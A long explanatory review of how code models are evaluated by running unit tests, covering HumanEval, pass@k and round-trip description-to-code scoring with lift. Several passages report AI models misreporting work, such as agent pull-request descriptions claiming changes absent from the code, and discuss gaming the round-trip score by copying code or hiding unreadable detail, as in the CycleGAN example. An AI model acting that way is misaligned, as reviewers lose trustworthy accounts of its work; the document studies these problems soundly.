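# Evaluating code models by regenerating code from text and running unit tests, and the noise this adds

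## How is a code model tested by running its code?

A code model is a language model that reads and writes computer programs. Researchers can check whether such a model describes a program accurately by having the program rewritten from the description. The model reads the code and explains it in ordinary language, then a second model (or a fresh copy of the first) writes a new program from the explanation without seeing the code. Researchers compare the behaviour of the two programs using unit tests, which are small programs that run a function on a chosen input and check the output. Both the tests and the scoring method come from HumanEval, a set of programming problems that OpenAI released in 2021 for a simpler purpose.

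Descriptions of code matter more than they used to because people write less code themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's own model, had written more than 80% of the code going into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's chief executive put the share of the company's new code that AI generates and engineers approve at 75%. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) describes developers as turning from authors into reviewers, and they have trouble keeping up. The practitioners in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) put working code into use before they understood it, and some asked for review tools that summarise what a change means.

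The agent that wrote the code often also writes the summary a reviewer reads. Most pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase, submitted for approval) from coding agents get no review, according to *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers who do look usually see the changed lines and the agent's description of them. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 pull requests from coding agents for mismatch between description and code and flagged 406 (1.7%). Among 432 faulty or partly faulty descriptions that they sorted by hand, the most common fault was claiming changes that the code did not contain.

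The real error rate is probably higher than 1.7%, because the score caught only 55% of the clear mismatches in 600 hand-labelled requests. The score weighs the length of a description against the amount of code changed, the kinds of file the description mentions and the type of task. It doesn't take into account what the code does, so a description with "more than 18" would pass even if the code has "at least 18".

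Comments inside code have the same problem. Michels and colleagues cite a study in which about a fifth of the comments from early frontier models contained inaccurate statements, which the standard automatic measures of text quality did not detect. Comments can't be run, so a compiler or a test can't reject a bad one the way it can reject bad code. Regenerating a program from its description is an attempt to solve this by turning the description into code that can be run.

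### Unit tests and HumanEval

Three lines of Python are enough to show a unit test:

```python
def is_adult(age):
    return age >= 18
assert is_adult(18) == True
```

The first two lines define a function, and the third tests it by running it on the input 18 and stopping with an error unless the result is True. If the programmer had typed `>` instead of `>=`, this test would fail, but a test on the input 30 would still pass. Whether testing catches the mistake therefore depends on which inputs the tester picks.

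*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 problems for measuring Codex, a GPT model trained further on public Python code. Each problem has a function header, which gives the function's name and inputs; a docstring, which is a description inside the function, just under the header; a reference solution; and an average of 7.7 unit tests. People wrote the docstrings, and many include a few sample inputs with the right outputs. The model gets the header and docstring and writes the rest of the function. The completed function then runs against the tests in a sandbox, which is sealed off so that a harmful program cannot damage the machine. The attempt counts as correct only if it passes every test.

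The problems vary widely in difficulty. In one, the model must write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and the largest Codex model succeeded in about 90% of attempts. In another, the function must sum the odd numbers in even positions, and the model succeeded in 17% of attempts. In a third, the model is given a function that scrambles a string by rotating its letters in groups of three and must write the function that unscrambles it. Codex succeeded in about 0.5% of attempts.

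Chen and colleagues had the problems written by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, the main public store of code, and could have solved existing problems from memory. More than ten public repositories held answers to problems from one contest site, Codeforces.

### Why researchers run the code

Before HumanEval, researchers mostly graded generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. They often used BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short runs of words two texts share. But many different programs do the same thing. `return not age < 18` shares little text with the second line of the example above, but behaves identically for any ordinary number. `return age > 18` differs from that line by one character and gives the wrong answer when `age` is 18, yet a text comparison scores it higher.

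Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for the largest Codex model's attempts at HumanEval and plotted the scores of passing and failing attempts separately for each problem. The two groups overlapped heavily, and programs that failed the tests often scored higher than programs that passed. The researchers also pointed out that developers already judge code by running it, and that teams commonly accept a change only after its tests pass. Research on translating between programming languages and on turning pseudocode into code had moved to unit tests a little earlier for similar reasons.

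A wrong program can still pass unit tests if none of them triggers the mistake. The later EvalPlus project found enough such cases in HumanEval to justify a much larger set of tests.

### From single attempts to pass@k

A code model can generate a different program each time it gets the same problem, so one attempt is weak evidence of its ability. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes every unit test. Generating only k programs per problem and counting the problems with at least one success gives a result that varies considerably from run to run. To reduce this variation, Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for smaller values of k.

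Suppose the model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass. Now draw k of the n at random. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, there are C(n, k) possible draws. A draw contains no success only if all k programs come from the n − c failures, which can happen in C(n−c, k) ways. The share of draws with at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

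and the benchmark score is the average of this over all the problems. When fewer than k programs failed, C(n−c, k) is zero and the problem scores 1. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. If each attempt passes independently with probability p, any group of k attempts contains a success with probability 1 − (1−p)^k, and the formula is just an average over all the groups of k in the batch.

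With n = 20 attempts and c = 5 passes, the formula for k = 1 gives 1 − 15/20 = 0.25, the share of attempts that passed. For k = 10, C(15, 10) is 3,003 and C(20, 10) is 184,756, so pass@10 is 1 − 0.016, or about 0.98. Putting the observed rate of 0.25 into 1 − (1−p)^k gives 0.94 instead. Chen and colleagues warn against this shortcut because it is biased, and for any k above 1 the bias is downward. The exact formula can involve very large numbers, such as C(200, 100), which has 59 digits. Their code avoids them by multiplying small fractions, which here are 6/16, 7/17, 8/18, 9/19 and 10/20 and also give 0.016.

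Averaging over problems can hide how the successes are distributed among them. For example, if a model attempts two problems 20 times each and passes 5 attempts on both, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is 0.98. If it passes 10 attempts on the first problem and none on the second, pass@1 is still 0.25, but pass@10 drops to 0.50, because more attempts don't help on a problem the model never solves. A low pass@1 can come from chance failures on many problems or consistent failure on a few, and telling which requires the results for each problem.

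Scores also depend on the sampling temperature. Near zero, the model almost always picks the likeliest next piece of text, and higher temperatures make less likely pieces more common. For a mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. That makes sense, since variety helps when only one of a hundred attempts has to succeed. But pass@100 is useful only if someone has tests to pick out the program that works. For a user who receives one program and has no tests, pass@1 is the relevant score.

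### Scores in 2021 and now

The 2021 results looked like this, with size given as the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex, 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 11.3% | 21.4% |

GPT-3, which had no special training on code, solved none of the problems. A version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions solved 37.7% of them with one attempt at each.

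Some failures occurred even though the text was clear. Chen and colleagues made up docstrings by chaining simple instructions such as "convert the string to lowercase", and found that each added instruction cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three. Another docstring asked Codex to add 3 to one variable, subtract 4 from two others, and return the product of those three and a fourth. Codex left out one of the subtractions and multiplied only two of the numbers. The text could also be at fault. While preparing training problems, the team noticed that some descriptions underspecified the function, so a reasonable program could fail the tests. A failed test does not show whether the model or the text was at fault.

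By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.6% on HumanEval. *OCTOPACK* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which adapted HumanEval to score explanations of code as well, already described the benchmark as close to saturation. Michels and colleagues now put frontier models at 95% or above, a consensus estimate because no single published figure exists.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave eight models five attempts at each of the 164 problems in HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with the extra EvalPlus tests. Pass@1 ranged from 90.7% for OpenAI's o3-pro to 95.2% for Claude Opus 5, with GPT-6 Astra at 94.8%. A program had to pass the original tests as well as the new ones, so the same programs would have scored at least as high on plain HumanEval.

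Differences of this size mean very little. One problem is worth 0.6 percentage points, more than the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The 95% confidence intervals run from 92.0% to 98.2% for Claude Opus 5 and from 86.2% to 94.8% for o3-pro, so even the intervals for the top and bottom models overlap. Yet on Li and colleagues' own benchmark of business tasks, the same eight models ranged from 19% to 67%. Repeating a test also changes the scores. When the team re-ran four older OpenAI models with the temperature at zero, the results differed from the published ones by 0.6 to 4.9 points, and GPT-4o-mini solved 137 problems in one run and 140 in another.

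Part of the remaining error comes from the benchmark, so no model can be expected to score 100%. Michels and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to faults in the data. In at least one clear case, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) dropped problem 32 because the reference solution failed the extended tests in the paper's setup.

Scores may also be too high because the problems have been public since 2021. Codex could not have seen these hand-written problems, but they are now ordinary training material. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that popular code benchmarks overlap substantially with open training data and that models do better on the overlapping part. The review keeps HumanEval+ only for comparison with older work. It is hard to tell how much of a 95% score comes from memorization, and Li and colleagues could not rule out memorization in their own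 score.

### The other direction

Even a perfect score on HumanEval would not show whether a model can describe code, because every problem gives the model text that a person wrote and asks for a program.

Chen and colleagues also studied generating docstrings from code for safety reasons, since docstrings could help people see what generated code is meant to do. They trained a version of Codex, called Codex-D, to produce a docstring from a function's header and body. Unit tests run programs, so they can't score a docstring. The researchers knew of no similar automatic check, so they read the docstrings themselves and accepted one only if it "uniquely and accurately specifies the code body".

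By that standard, 20.3% of the docstrings were correct, compared with 32.2% of the programs from the comparable code-writing model at the same temperature. The most common mistakes were leaving out an important detail, such as rounding to two decimal places, and relying on the function's name, which led Codex-D to describe a problem unrelated to the code. Because grading docstrings by hand was slow, the researchers graded only ten per problem, 1,640 in all, compared with 200 programs per problem, which they graded by running tests.

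## How can unit tests score a description of code?

Before 2023, researchers scored a model's description of code either by reading it or by comparing its wording with a human-written description. Reading is more reliable, but it is slow and takes judgement. Chen and colleagues had to decide how to grade docstrings from Codex-D that copied out the code. They marked these wrong because a copy is accurate but explains nothing. They ignored the incorrect sample tests that Codex-D often added. Some docstrings were useless in ways that no rule would have covered, such as "I just found this function online".

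With ten attempts per function, Codex-D wrote at least one correct docstring for 46.5% of the functions, compared with 20.3% with a single attempt. But someone has to read the ten docstrings to find a correct one, whereas unit tests can be used to find a correct program.

### Comparing words

A quick alternative to running unit tests is to compare the description with a reference description using BLEU, which counts the word sequences they share and penalises descriptions that are too short. METEOR is similar but also matches synonyms and different forms of the same word.

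If the reference description is "returns True if the age is at least 18", then "returns True if the age is more than 18" shares seven of its nine words but is wrong. "Checks whether someone has turned 18" is right even though it shares only the number.

Word-overlap scores still agree with human ratings of code descriptions better than guessing would. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeExp*, had people rate descriptions of 180 Python functions and checked how well seven automatic scores agreed with the ratings. METEOR and BLEU, which both measure word overlap, agreed best overall, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.36. Tau is the share of description pairs that the score ranks the same way as the raters, minus the share it ranks the opposite way. Guessing would give about 0 and perfect agreement 1. Without ties, a tau of 0.36 means that the score picks the description people preferred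 68% of the time.

Much of that agreement concerns style. For BLEU, tau was 0.55 when people rated how fluent a description was, but only 0.33 when they rated how well it fitted the code. The references are often poor, too. Cui and colleagues had annotators check a large collection of real docstrings. Of the 11,900 functions with branches (places where the code does different things in different cases), 6,300 had a docstring that described none of the branches. A model that explained the branches would get no credit for doing so if its description were compared with such a docstring. The researchers recommended BLEU and METEOR as the best scores available, but acknowledged that none of the seven did enough to verify meaning.

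### The round trip in HumanEvalExplain

Chen and colleagues came close to another solution when they used Codex-D to choose among several programs that Codex had written from the same docstring. They picked the program from which Codex-D was most likely to reproduce the docstring. This worked better than picking at random, but worse than picking the program to which Codex had given the highest average probability. The process went from text to code and back to text, so it didn't end with a program to test.

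Muennighoff and colleagues started from the code instead. Their OctoPack project included HumanEvalPack, a benchmark that extends HumanEval to three tasks (writing, repairing and explaining code) in six programming languages. People wrote the solutions in the five new languages by hand, because earlier multilingual versions of HumanEval had translated only the tests and so had no solutions in those languages for a model to explain.

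The explanation task, HumanEvalExplain, is a round trip from code to a description and back to code. The model that writes the description is the describer, and the model that turns it back into code is the regenerator. In HumanEvalExplain the same model does both jobs. For the first Python problem, the procedure goes like this:

1. The describer gets a correct function without its docstring, and the instruction "Provide a concise natural language description of the code using at most 213 characters." The limit differs between problems, because it equals the length of the hidden docstring.
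2. A script enforces the limit and deletes any stretch of 20 or more characters that the description shares with the solution. This stops the model from passing by copying the code.
3. The same model starts afresh, without the original code. It gets what is left of the description and the instruction "Write functional code in Python according to the description."
4. The model also gets the function header, and writes the rest of the function.
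5. The HumanEval tests run on the new function.

The header in this case is:

```python
def has_close_elements(numbers: List[float], threshold: float) -> bool:
```

The regenerator needs the function header because the tests call the function by name, and a description may not mention that name. Most of the models received the header as the start of their answer and continued from there. GPT-4 would not continue a partial answer, so its prompt gave the header after the words "Start your code with:".

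But a reader can guess most of what a function does from a header like this one, which gives the name `has_close_elements` and shows that the function takes a list of numbers and a threshold. A pass is therefore weak evidence for the description unless researchers also know the lift, which is the pass rate with the description minus the pass rate with an uninformative line in its place. The name can also mislead the regenerator if the code does something slightly different from what the name suggests.

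The round trip works as intended in a simple case. The Python function `truncate_number` returns `number % 1.0`, the part of a number after the decimal point. GPT-4 wrote that the function "returns its fractional part by using the modulus operator with 1.0", and from that description it reproduced the original line exactly.

A failed test can also show that a description is incomplete. One JavaScript function returns the even digits between two numbers. BLOOMZ, a large multilingual model, described it as "Generate a list of integers from a to b", and then wrote a function that returned every integer in the range. The function rightly failed the tests because the description had left out the word "even".

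GPT-4's description of `truncate_number` is close to a line-by-line paraphrase of the code, which the procedure does nothing to discourage. The script detects only copied code, and only in stretches of 20 or more characters, so it would miss a copy of the shortest Python solution, which has 16. A high score on HumanEvalExplain means that the descriptions contained enough information to rebuild the functions. It doesn't show whether they would help a human reader.

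### The 2023 results

These are the Python scores that Muennighoff and colleagues published, as pass@1. The middle column is the ordinary HumanEval task.

| Model | Code from the human docstring | Code from the model's own description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 64.6% |
| WizardCoder | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| OctoCoder | 46.2% | 35.1% |
| OctoGeeX | 44.7% | 30.4% |
| InstructCodeT5+ | 37.0% | 20.8% |
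| CodeGeeX2 | 35.9% | 0% |
| StarCoder | 33.6% | 0% |
| StarChat-β | 33.5% | 25.4% |
| BLOOMZ | 15.6% | 14.7% |

Every model did worse with its own descriptions than with the human docstrings. GPT-4 had one attempt at each problem, so its scores correspond to 142 functions that passed the tests when written from the human docstrings and 106 when written from its own descriptions. The other models had 20 attempts at each.

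Dividing the last column by the middle one probably doesn't give a reliable share of the functions that a model described correctly. The result is 75% for GPT-4 but 94% for BLOOMZ, which seems too high for a model that left out the even digits. The few functions that BLOOMZ could write at all were probably easy ones that needed little description.

StarCoder and CodeGeeX2 both scored 0 because they wrote code when asked for a description. The team read the first ten Python outputs from each model and set the model's score to 0 if none of them was an explanation. In one Java example, the script deleted all but a few fragments of the code StarCoder had copied. StarCoder then used the fragments to write a function that counted how often the letter "t" appeared.

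StarCoder scored 19.4% with a different prompt. It had learned to fill gaps in the middle of a file during its original training, so the team gave it the function with a gap where the docstring would go. Its earlier score of zero was due at least as much to the prompt as to any inability to describe code.

OctoCoder is StarCoder with further training on instructions and answers, and the team tried several sets of training data before settling on one. The comparison between them is some of the better evidence that the round trip responds to the quality of descriptions:

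| Further training for StarCoder | Code from the human docstring | Code from its own description |
|---|---|---|
| Answers consisting of code | 43.0% | 0.6% |
| Dialogues, mostly in ordinary language | 46.4% | 34.5% |
| The same dialogues plus a set with many short answers | 45.0% | 28.4% |

The three versions were almost equally good at writing code from a docstring, so a difference in coding ability can't explain the large differences in the last column. Muennighoff and colleagues blame the drop from 34.5% to 28.4% on a tendency to answer briefly, which leaves too much out of the descriptions.

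The team also scored OctoCoder's descriptions with BLEU and METEOR, using the human docstrings as references and keeping the best of 20 descriptions for each problem. In Python, the descriptions scored 7.1 out of 100 on BLEU when it counted single words, and 7.8 on METEOR. When BLEU counted longer phrases, they scored 0.0 in all six languages, so that version can't be used for ranking.

The word scores and the tests also gave opposite results for Rust, where OctoCoder had its lowest pass rate (14.8%) but its highest BLEU (8.1) and METEOR (9.4) scores. Muennighoff and colleagues think the word scores were probably higher because the Rust docstrings contain no sample calls, which a prose description would not match. That is a good reason to distrust the word scores here. But the pass rate is also an imperfect measure of the Rust descriptions, because it depends on how well OctoCoder writes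 Rust. Even from human docstrings, OctoCoder passed only 23.4% of the time in Rust, about half its rate in Python.

### Why a correct description can fail

An accurate description can still lead to a failed test, for reasons that have little to do with how well the model read the code.

Length is one cause. Muennighoff and colleagues found that all the models often wrote far more characters than the prompt allowed, and the script then cut off the end. StarChat-β had to describe a C++ function that counts the numbers above 10 whose first and last digits are both odd. It spent most of its 296 characters on the libraries the code used and on a false claim that the function solved a problem from the website LeetCode. The text broke off just as it began to say what the function takes as input, and the regenerated program had nothing to do with the original. The test can't show whether StarChat-β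 would have gone on to describe the function correctly.

The character limit is less strict than it sounds, at least in Python. The first problem's limit of 213 characters is the length of the whole docstring, including two sample calls and their results. The sentence that says what the function does is only 97 characters long, so the describer could use more than twice as many characters for prose as the docstring's author did. Rust docstrings have no sample calls, and their average limit is 231 characters, compared with 354 in Python.

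Sample calls also help the regenerator by settling details that prose often leaves open, such as whether a function returns a number or text that looks like one. Most human docstrings in Python include such examples, but short descriptions written from the code usually don't, so comparing 86.6% with 64.6% is somewhat unfair to GPT-4's descriptions. The missing examples probably aren't the main reason for the gap, though. In Rust the human docstrings have no examples either, and GPT-4 still dropped from 67.1% to 42.7%, a slightly larger fall than in Python. The tighter limit in Rust may have contributed to that fall, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

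The regenerator can also cause failures. GPT-4 failed on 13% of the Python problems even when it had the human docstring, and OctoCoder failed on more than half. Some failures are trivial. In one Go problem, GPT-4 wrote a function to rescale a list of numbers but imported a math library it never used. Go does not compile programs with unused imports, so the attempt counted as wrong. During a round trip, an error like this counts against the describer.

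When the same model writes the description and regenerates the code from it, poor coding ability lowers its description score, even if it explains code well. Using the same model may also raise the score, because it might interpret its own vague phrases correctly when another reader would not.

### Later uses of the task

Other developers adopted HumanEvalExplain for a while, mostly to compare open models. *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (Szalontai, Szalay and colleagues, 2024) collects Python scores that the developers of the WaveCoder models measured. MagiCoder-DS scored 55.5%, the best WaveCoder model 48.2%, DeepSeekCoder-6.7B 43.9% and CodeLlama-Instruct-13B 40.2%. All four scores are between OctoCoder's 35.1% and GPT-4's 64.6%.

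Alizadeh, Belchev and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of AI-Assisted Coding*, used the Python part of HumanEvalPack in a study of how much energy models consume, and later extended the study to newer models. They considered three regenerators: the describer itself, as in OctoPack; the best of the models they were testing; and GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI. They chose GPT-4o-mini for every describer, to avoid bias. The results look very different from those of 2023:

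| Model | Code from the human docstring | GPT-4o-mini's code from the model's docstring |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 84.8% | 74.4% |
| Granite Code 20B | 62.2% | 50.6% |
| Gemma 3n E4B, compressed to 8 bits | 58.5% | 76.2% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 37.2% | 45.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 18.3% | 68.9% |

GPT-4o-mini rebuilt more than two thirds of the functions from Gemma 2B's docstrings, although Gemma 2B could write fewer than a fifth of them itself. Gemma 2B would almost certainly have scored far lower if it had regenerated the code from its own docstrings. GPT-4o-mini may have succeeded because small models are much better at describing code than at writing it, or because it filled in what the docstrings left out, using clues such as the function's name or its memory of the benchmark. Alizadeh and colleagues also included a sample input and output in each describer's prompt, and any sample that ended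 up in the docstring would have helped GPT-4o-mini. They did not test GPT-4o-mini with an uninformative docstring, which would help to separate these explanations.

Using one regenerator makes it easier to compare the describers. The scores in the main results range from 43.9% to 76.2%, and since GPT-4o-mini wrote all the code, most of that variation must come from the docstrings.

These scores aren't comparable with the 2023 scores because the regenerator is different. Alizadeh and colleagues also tested only models with up to 20 billion parameters that people can run on their own hardware, so the results don't cover the strongest models.

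### HumanEvalFix

The repair task in HumanEvalPack, HumanEvalFix, uses the same 164 functions with one bug planted in each. A member of the team wrote the bugs by hand so that the code still runs but fails at least one unit test. The bugs are wrong values (44), missing logic (33), surplus logic (31), wrong operators (25), wrong variables (23) and wrong function calls (8). In one operator bug, a function that should report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero checks `balance == 0` instead of `balance < 0`. The model gets the faulty function with its unit tests and has to correct it. GPT-4 corrected 47.0% of the Python functions. In one failure, the function cubed a number when the tests required its square, and GPT-4 replied that there didn't seem to be any bugs.

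## How much of a round-trip score comes from the description?

A regenerator can sometimes write a function from its header alone, but Muennighoff and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened in HumanEvalExplain. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) measured this by replacing the description with an uninformative line and running the tests again. On HumanEval, the descriptions accounted for about three quarters of the best model's score and none of the worst model's.

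### Round-trip correctness

Allamanis and colleagues wanted to test models on ordinary software, for which nobody has written benchmark problems. They adapted property-based testing, in which programmers check a rule that should hold for every input. For example, compressing and then decompressing a file should return the original. A round trip through a description should likewise preserve what the code does.

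The describer, which they call the forward model, reads code x and writes a description y. The regenerator, or backward model, reads y and writes new code x̂. A function sim(x̂, x) then compares the two programs. In the main experiments, it is 1 if the new code passes all the unit tests and 0 otherwise. Round-trip correctness (RTC) is the expected value of this result:

RTC(x) = E_y [ E_x̂ [ sim(x̂, x) ] ]

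The inner expectation is the chance that a given description leads to code that passes. The outer expectation averages that chance over all the descriptions the describer might write, weighted by how likely each one is.

There are far too many possible descriptions and programs to compute this exactly. Researchers can estimate it by drawing N_f descriptions, having the regenerator write N_b programs from each, and taking the share that pass:

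RTC(x) ≈ (number of programs that pass) / (N_f × N_b)

Allamanis and colleagues drew three descriptions of each piece of code and one program from each description, so a function could score 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. They generated the descriptions at a temperature of 0.8 so that the three would differ, and the programs at 0.1 so that each would stay close to the model's most likely program. They didn't try other settings because their time and computing power were limited.

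Descriptions could have at most 128 characters, so that wordy models would gain no advantage. The limit in HumanEvalExplain was much looser, averaging 354 characters in Python.

For HumanEval, the team removed the docstring and had the model describe the function's body. For code from real projects, the model writing the description received a few lines inside a larger file. The model regenerating the code received the same file with those lines replaced by a TODO comment containing the description.

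### Lift

To find out how much the description contributes, Allamanis and colleagues replaced it with the comment "TODO: Implement." The lift is the difference between the two pass rates. Writing ε for the uninformative comment,

lift(x) = RTC(x) − E_x̂ [ sim(x̂, x) ], where the regenerator writes x̂ from ε

The table gives their HumanEval results. The last column, the round-trip score minus the lift, is the share of functions the model could write with no description.

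| Model | Code from the human docstring | Code from the model's own description | Lift (points) | Code with no description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 30.4 | 9.8% |
| Gemini v1 Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 19.6 | 15.2% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3% | 31.7% | 20.7 | 11.0% |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4% | 18.9% | 3.7 | 15.2% |
| PaLM 2-S* | 37.6% | 18.3% | 9.8 | 8.5% |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 29.3% | 10.6% | 3.3 | 7.3% |
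| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.3% | −0.2 | 8.5% |

DeepSeekCoder regenerated about 10% of the functions from the header alone, which is a quarter of its round-trip score. Gemini v1 Pro regenerated about 15%, which is 44% of its score. Separating the header's contribution from the description's matters most when comparing Gemini Nano 2 and PaLM 2-S*. Gemini Nano 2 has a slightly higher round-trip score, but PaLM 2-S* gained more than twice as much from its descriptions.

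Lift is a net figure. Gemini v1 Pro's 19.6 points could mean that its descriptions moved about 20% of the functions from failing to passing and none from passing to failing, or that they moved 25% to passing and 5% to failing. The averages would be about the same in both cases.

PaLM 2-S's lift of −0.2 points is too small to show that the descriptions confused the regenerator, a possible cause of negative lift. With 164 functions and three descriptions of each, 0.2 points is one program out of 492, and the round-trip scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over repeated runs.

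A lift near zero may mean that the descriptions are uninformative, or that the functions are so easy that the regenerator needs no help. The first explanation is more likely for PaLM 2-S, because it wrote 19.5% of the functions correctly from the human docstrings. Better text could evidently help it, although some of that help came from the sample calls in the docstrings.

The second explanation would be a serious problem for a model that had memorised HumanEval. If the model could write 90% of the functions from their headers alone, its lift could not exceed 10 points, however good its descriptions were.

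### The correlation with coding ability

Across the seven models, round-trip scores on HumanEval correlated with ordinary pass@1 at 0.96, as did those on ARCADE, a benchmark of data-analysis problems. Model size can't fully explain this, because the two scores still rise together across the three PaLM 2 models, which have the same number of parameters. Allamanis and colleagues conclude that round-trip correctness is a valid way to measure models where no human-written problems exist.

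Because the round-trip score follows pass@1 so closely, it is useful for measuring coding ability but less so for measuring descriptions. The model never describes anything in ordinary HumanEval, so the round-trip score could mostly reflect how well the regenerator writes code.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't solve the problem. The lifts in the table have a correlation of about 0.95 with pass@1, almost as high as the correlation for the round-trip scores. Models that write better code may also write better descriptions, or they may just make better use of equally good descriptions. Since each model worked only from its own descriptions, the results can't separate these explanations. Allamanis and colleagues call lift only a "weak measure" of the ability to describe code.

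### Code from real projects

The team then used code not written for a benchmark. They started with 77 open-source Python projects that had working test suites and sampled passages of 32 to 384 characters, leaving out any that could be removed without making a test fail. This gave them 5,961 passages from 58 projects. They gave the regenerator at most 1,024 characters of surrounding code.

The average lift was 21.5 points for Gemini Pro and 7.0 for Gemini Nano 2, compared with 19.6 and 3.7 on HumanEval. Allamanis and colleagues suggest that HumanEval's headers reveal more of the answer than the code around a typical passage does.

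Scores varied widely between projects. They were high for a collection of textbook algorithms and lowest for jedi, a library that analyses Python code. The two models mostly scored low on the same projects, with a correlation of 0.75 between their scores.

One passage comes from more-itertools, a library of tools for working with sequences. The function goes through a sequence and returns the items that it hasn't seen among the last n. It keeps those n items in `window` and counts them in `counts`. Gemini Pro had to describe the lines that update the counts when the oldest item is about to leave. With a variable renamed and the two inner branches swapped, they are equivalent to this:

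```python
if len(window) == n:
    oldest = window[0]
    if counts[oldest] > 1:
        counts[oldest] -= 1
    else:
        del counts[oldest]
```

The first description included how to update the count but left out the condition in the first line, that the window must be full. The regenerator wrote code that removes an item every time, which fails on the first item because the window is still empty.

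The second description included the condition and added that the code should "discard the oldest element". The original code only looks at the oldest element, and the window drops it automatically when a new one arrives. The regenerated code followed the phrase literally and removed the element explicitly. The result is the same in this function, so the code passed.

The third description was a formula that wrongly picks out the newest item instead of the oldest, and the regenerator copied the formula into code that failed.

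One of the three programs passed, so the passage scored 1/3. All three were reasonable readings of their descriptions, so the failures here came from the describer. The description that passed was also slightly inaccurate, but the tests couldn't detect this because it made no difference in that function. The example is hand-picked, but Allamanis and colleagues report that descriptions often left out an important part of the logic.

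### Describing an edit

Allamanis and colleagues also had models describe changes to code. The describer sees the old and new versions and explains the difference. The regenerator gets the old version and the description and must produce the new version. To measure lift, the researchers replaced the description with the single word "Edit."

The experiment used 1,000 code changes in nine programming languages from CodeReviewer, a dataset that pairs changes on GitHub with reviewers' comments. No unit tests were available for these changes, so the regenerated code had to match the new version exactly.

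Gemini Pro scored 12.9% with a lift of 12.4 points, and Gemini Nano 2 scored 5.2% with a lift of 4.8, so nearly all of both scores came from the descriptions. A function's header often shows what the function should do, but old code rarely shows what the next edit will be.

The low scores are partly due to exact matching, which rejects a correct edit if the regenerator uses a different variable name. Longer code is also harder to match. For Gemini Nano 2, outputs averaged 303 characters on the edits where at least one attempt matched and 454 on the rest.

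A looser comparison would be worse. Comparing the code with BLEU, the word-overlap score, hides most of the difference between Gemini Pro, which got 73.7, and Gemini Nano 2, which got 72.3. An edit leaves most of the code unchanged, so a model can get a high BLEU score by returning the old version.

The round trip was a much better guide to the descriptions' quality than comparing them with the reviewers' comments. In one change, a programmer replaced `localhost` with `127.0.0.1`, but the reviewer's comment was about checking whether another program had finished. Gemini Pro's three descriptions all mentioned the replacement and led to the exact edit, but their average BLEU score against the comment was 1.8 out of 100.

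But the round trip checks only the parts of a description that affect the code. Another change replaced a method called `Size` with one called `Length`, which the reviewer thought was clearer. One model-written description said that `Length` would work better across versions of Go, which nothing in the change supports. The regenerator still made the right edit, so the description got full credit, although it would have misled a reviewer about the reason for the change.

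### Passing without a good description

A describer can get a perfect score by copying the code into the description. The regenerator copies it back out and the tests pass. Lift doesn't catch this, because copied code helps the regenerator so much that the lift is very large. The 128-character limit prevents copying of long functions but not short ones.

Allamanis and colleagues think copying is unlikely in models with ordinary training. They warn that it could arise naturally if developers trained a model to maximise the round-trip score, since copying is the easiest way to get a high score.

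*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a similar case with images, in which researchers trained a system called CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into maps and then back into the original photographs. A simple map can't show everything in a photograph, so the system learned to encode the missing detail in the map image. The reconstructions were good because they drew on this detail, which was not in a form people could read.

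Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose a describer always writes "over 18" for `age >= 18`, and the regenerator always turns "over 18" back into `age >= 18`. Every test passes, but a person reading the description would think 18-year-olds don't qualify.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, proved a theorem about when a perfect round trip guarantees a correct description. They used round trips to prepare training data for a model that writes Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. DeepSeek-V3 described about 150,000 pieces of code, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote code from the descriptions. The researchers kept an example for the final stage of training only if the original and regenerated code behaved the same in simulation.

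According to the theorem, if the round trip preserves behaviour with probability 1, then the description and the regenerated code are both correct with probability 1. This depends on the assumption that any output a model is certain to produce for a given input is correct. The "over 18" example breaks this assumption, because the describer always makes the same mistake. The theorem therefore rules out cancelling errors only by assuming that models don't make consistent mistakes. Passing once is also much weaker evidence than passing with probability 1.

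This may be acceptable for filtering training data, where a few bad examples probably do little damage. It is a bigger problem when someone wants to know whether a particular description is accurate.

### One model or two?

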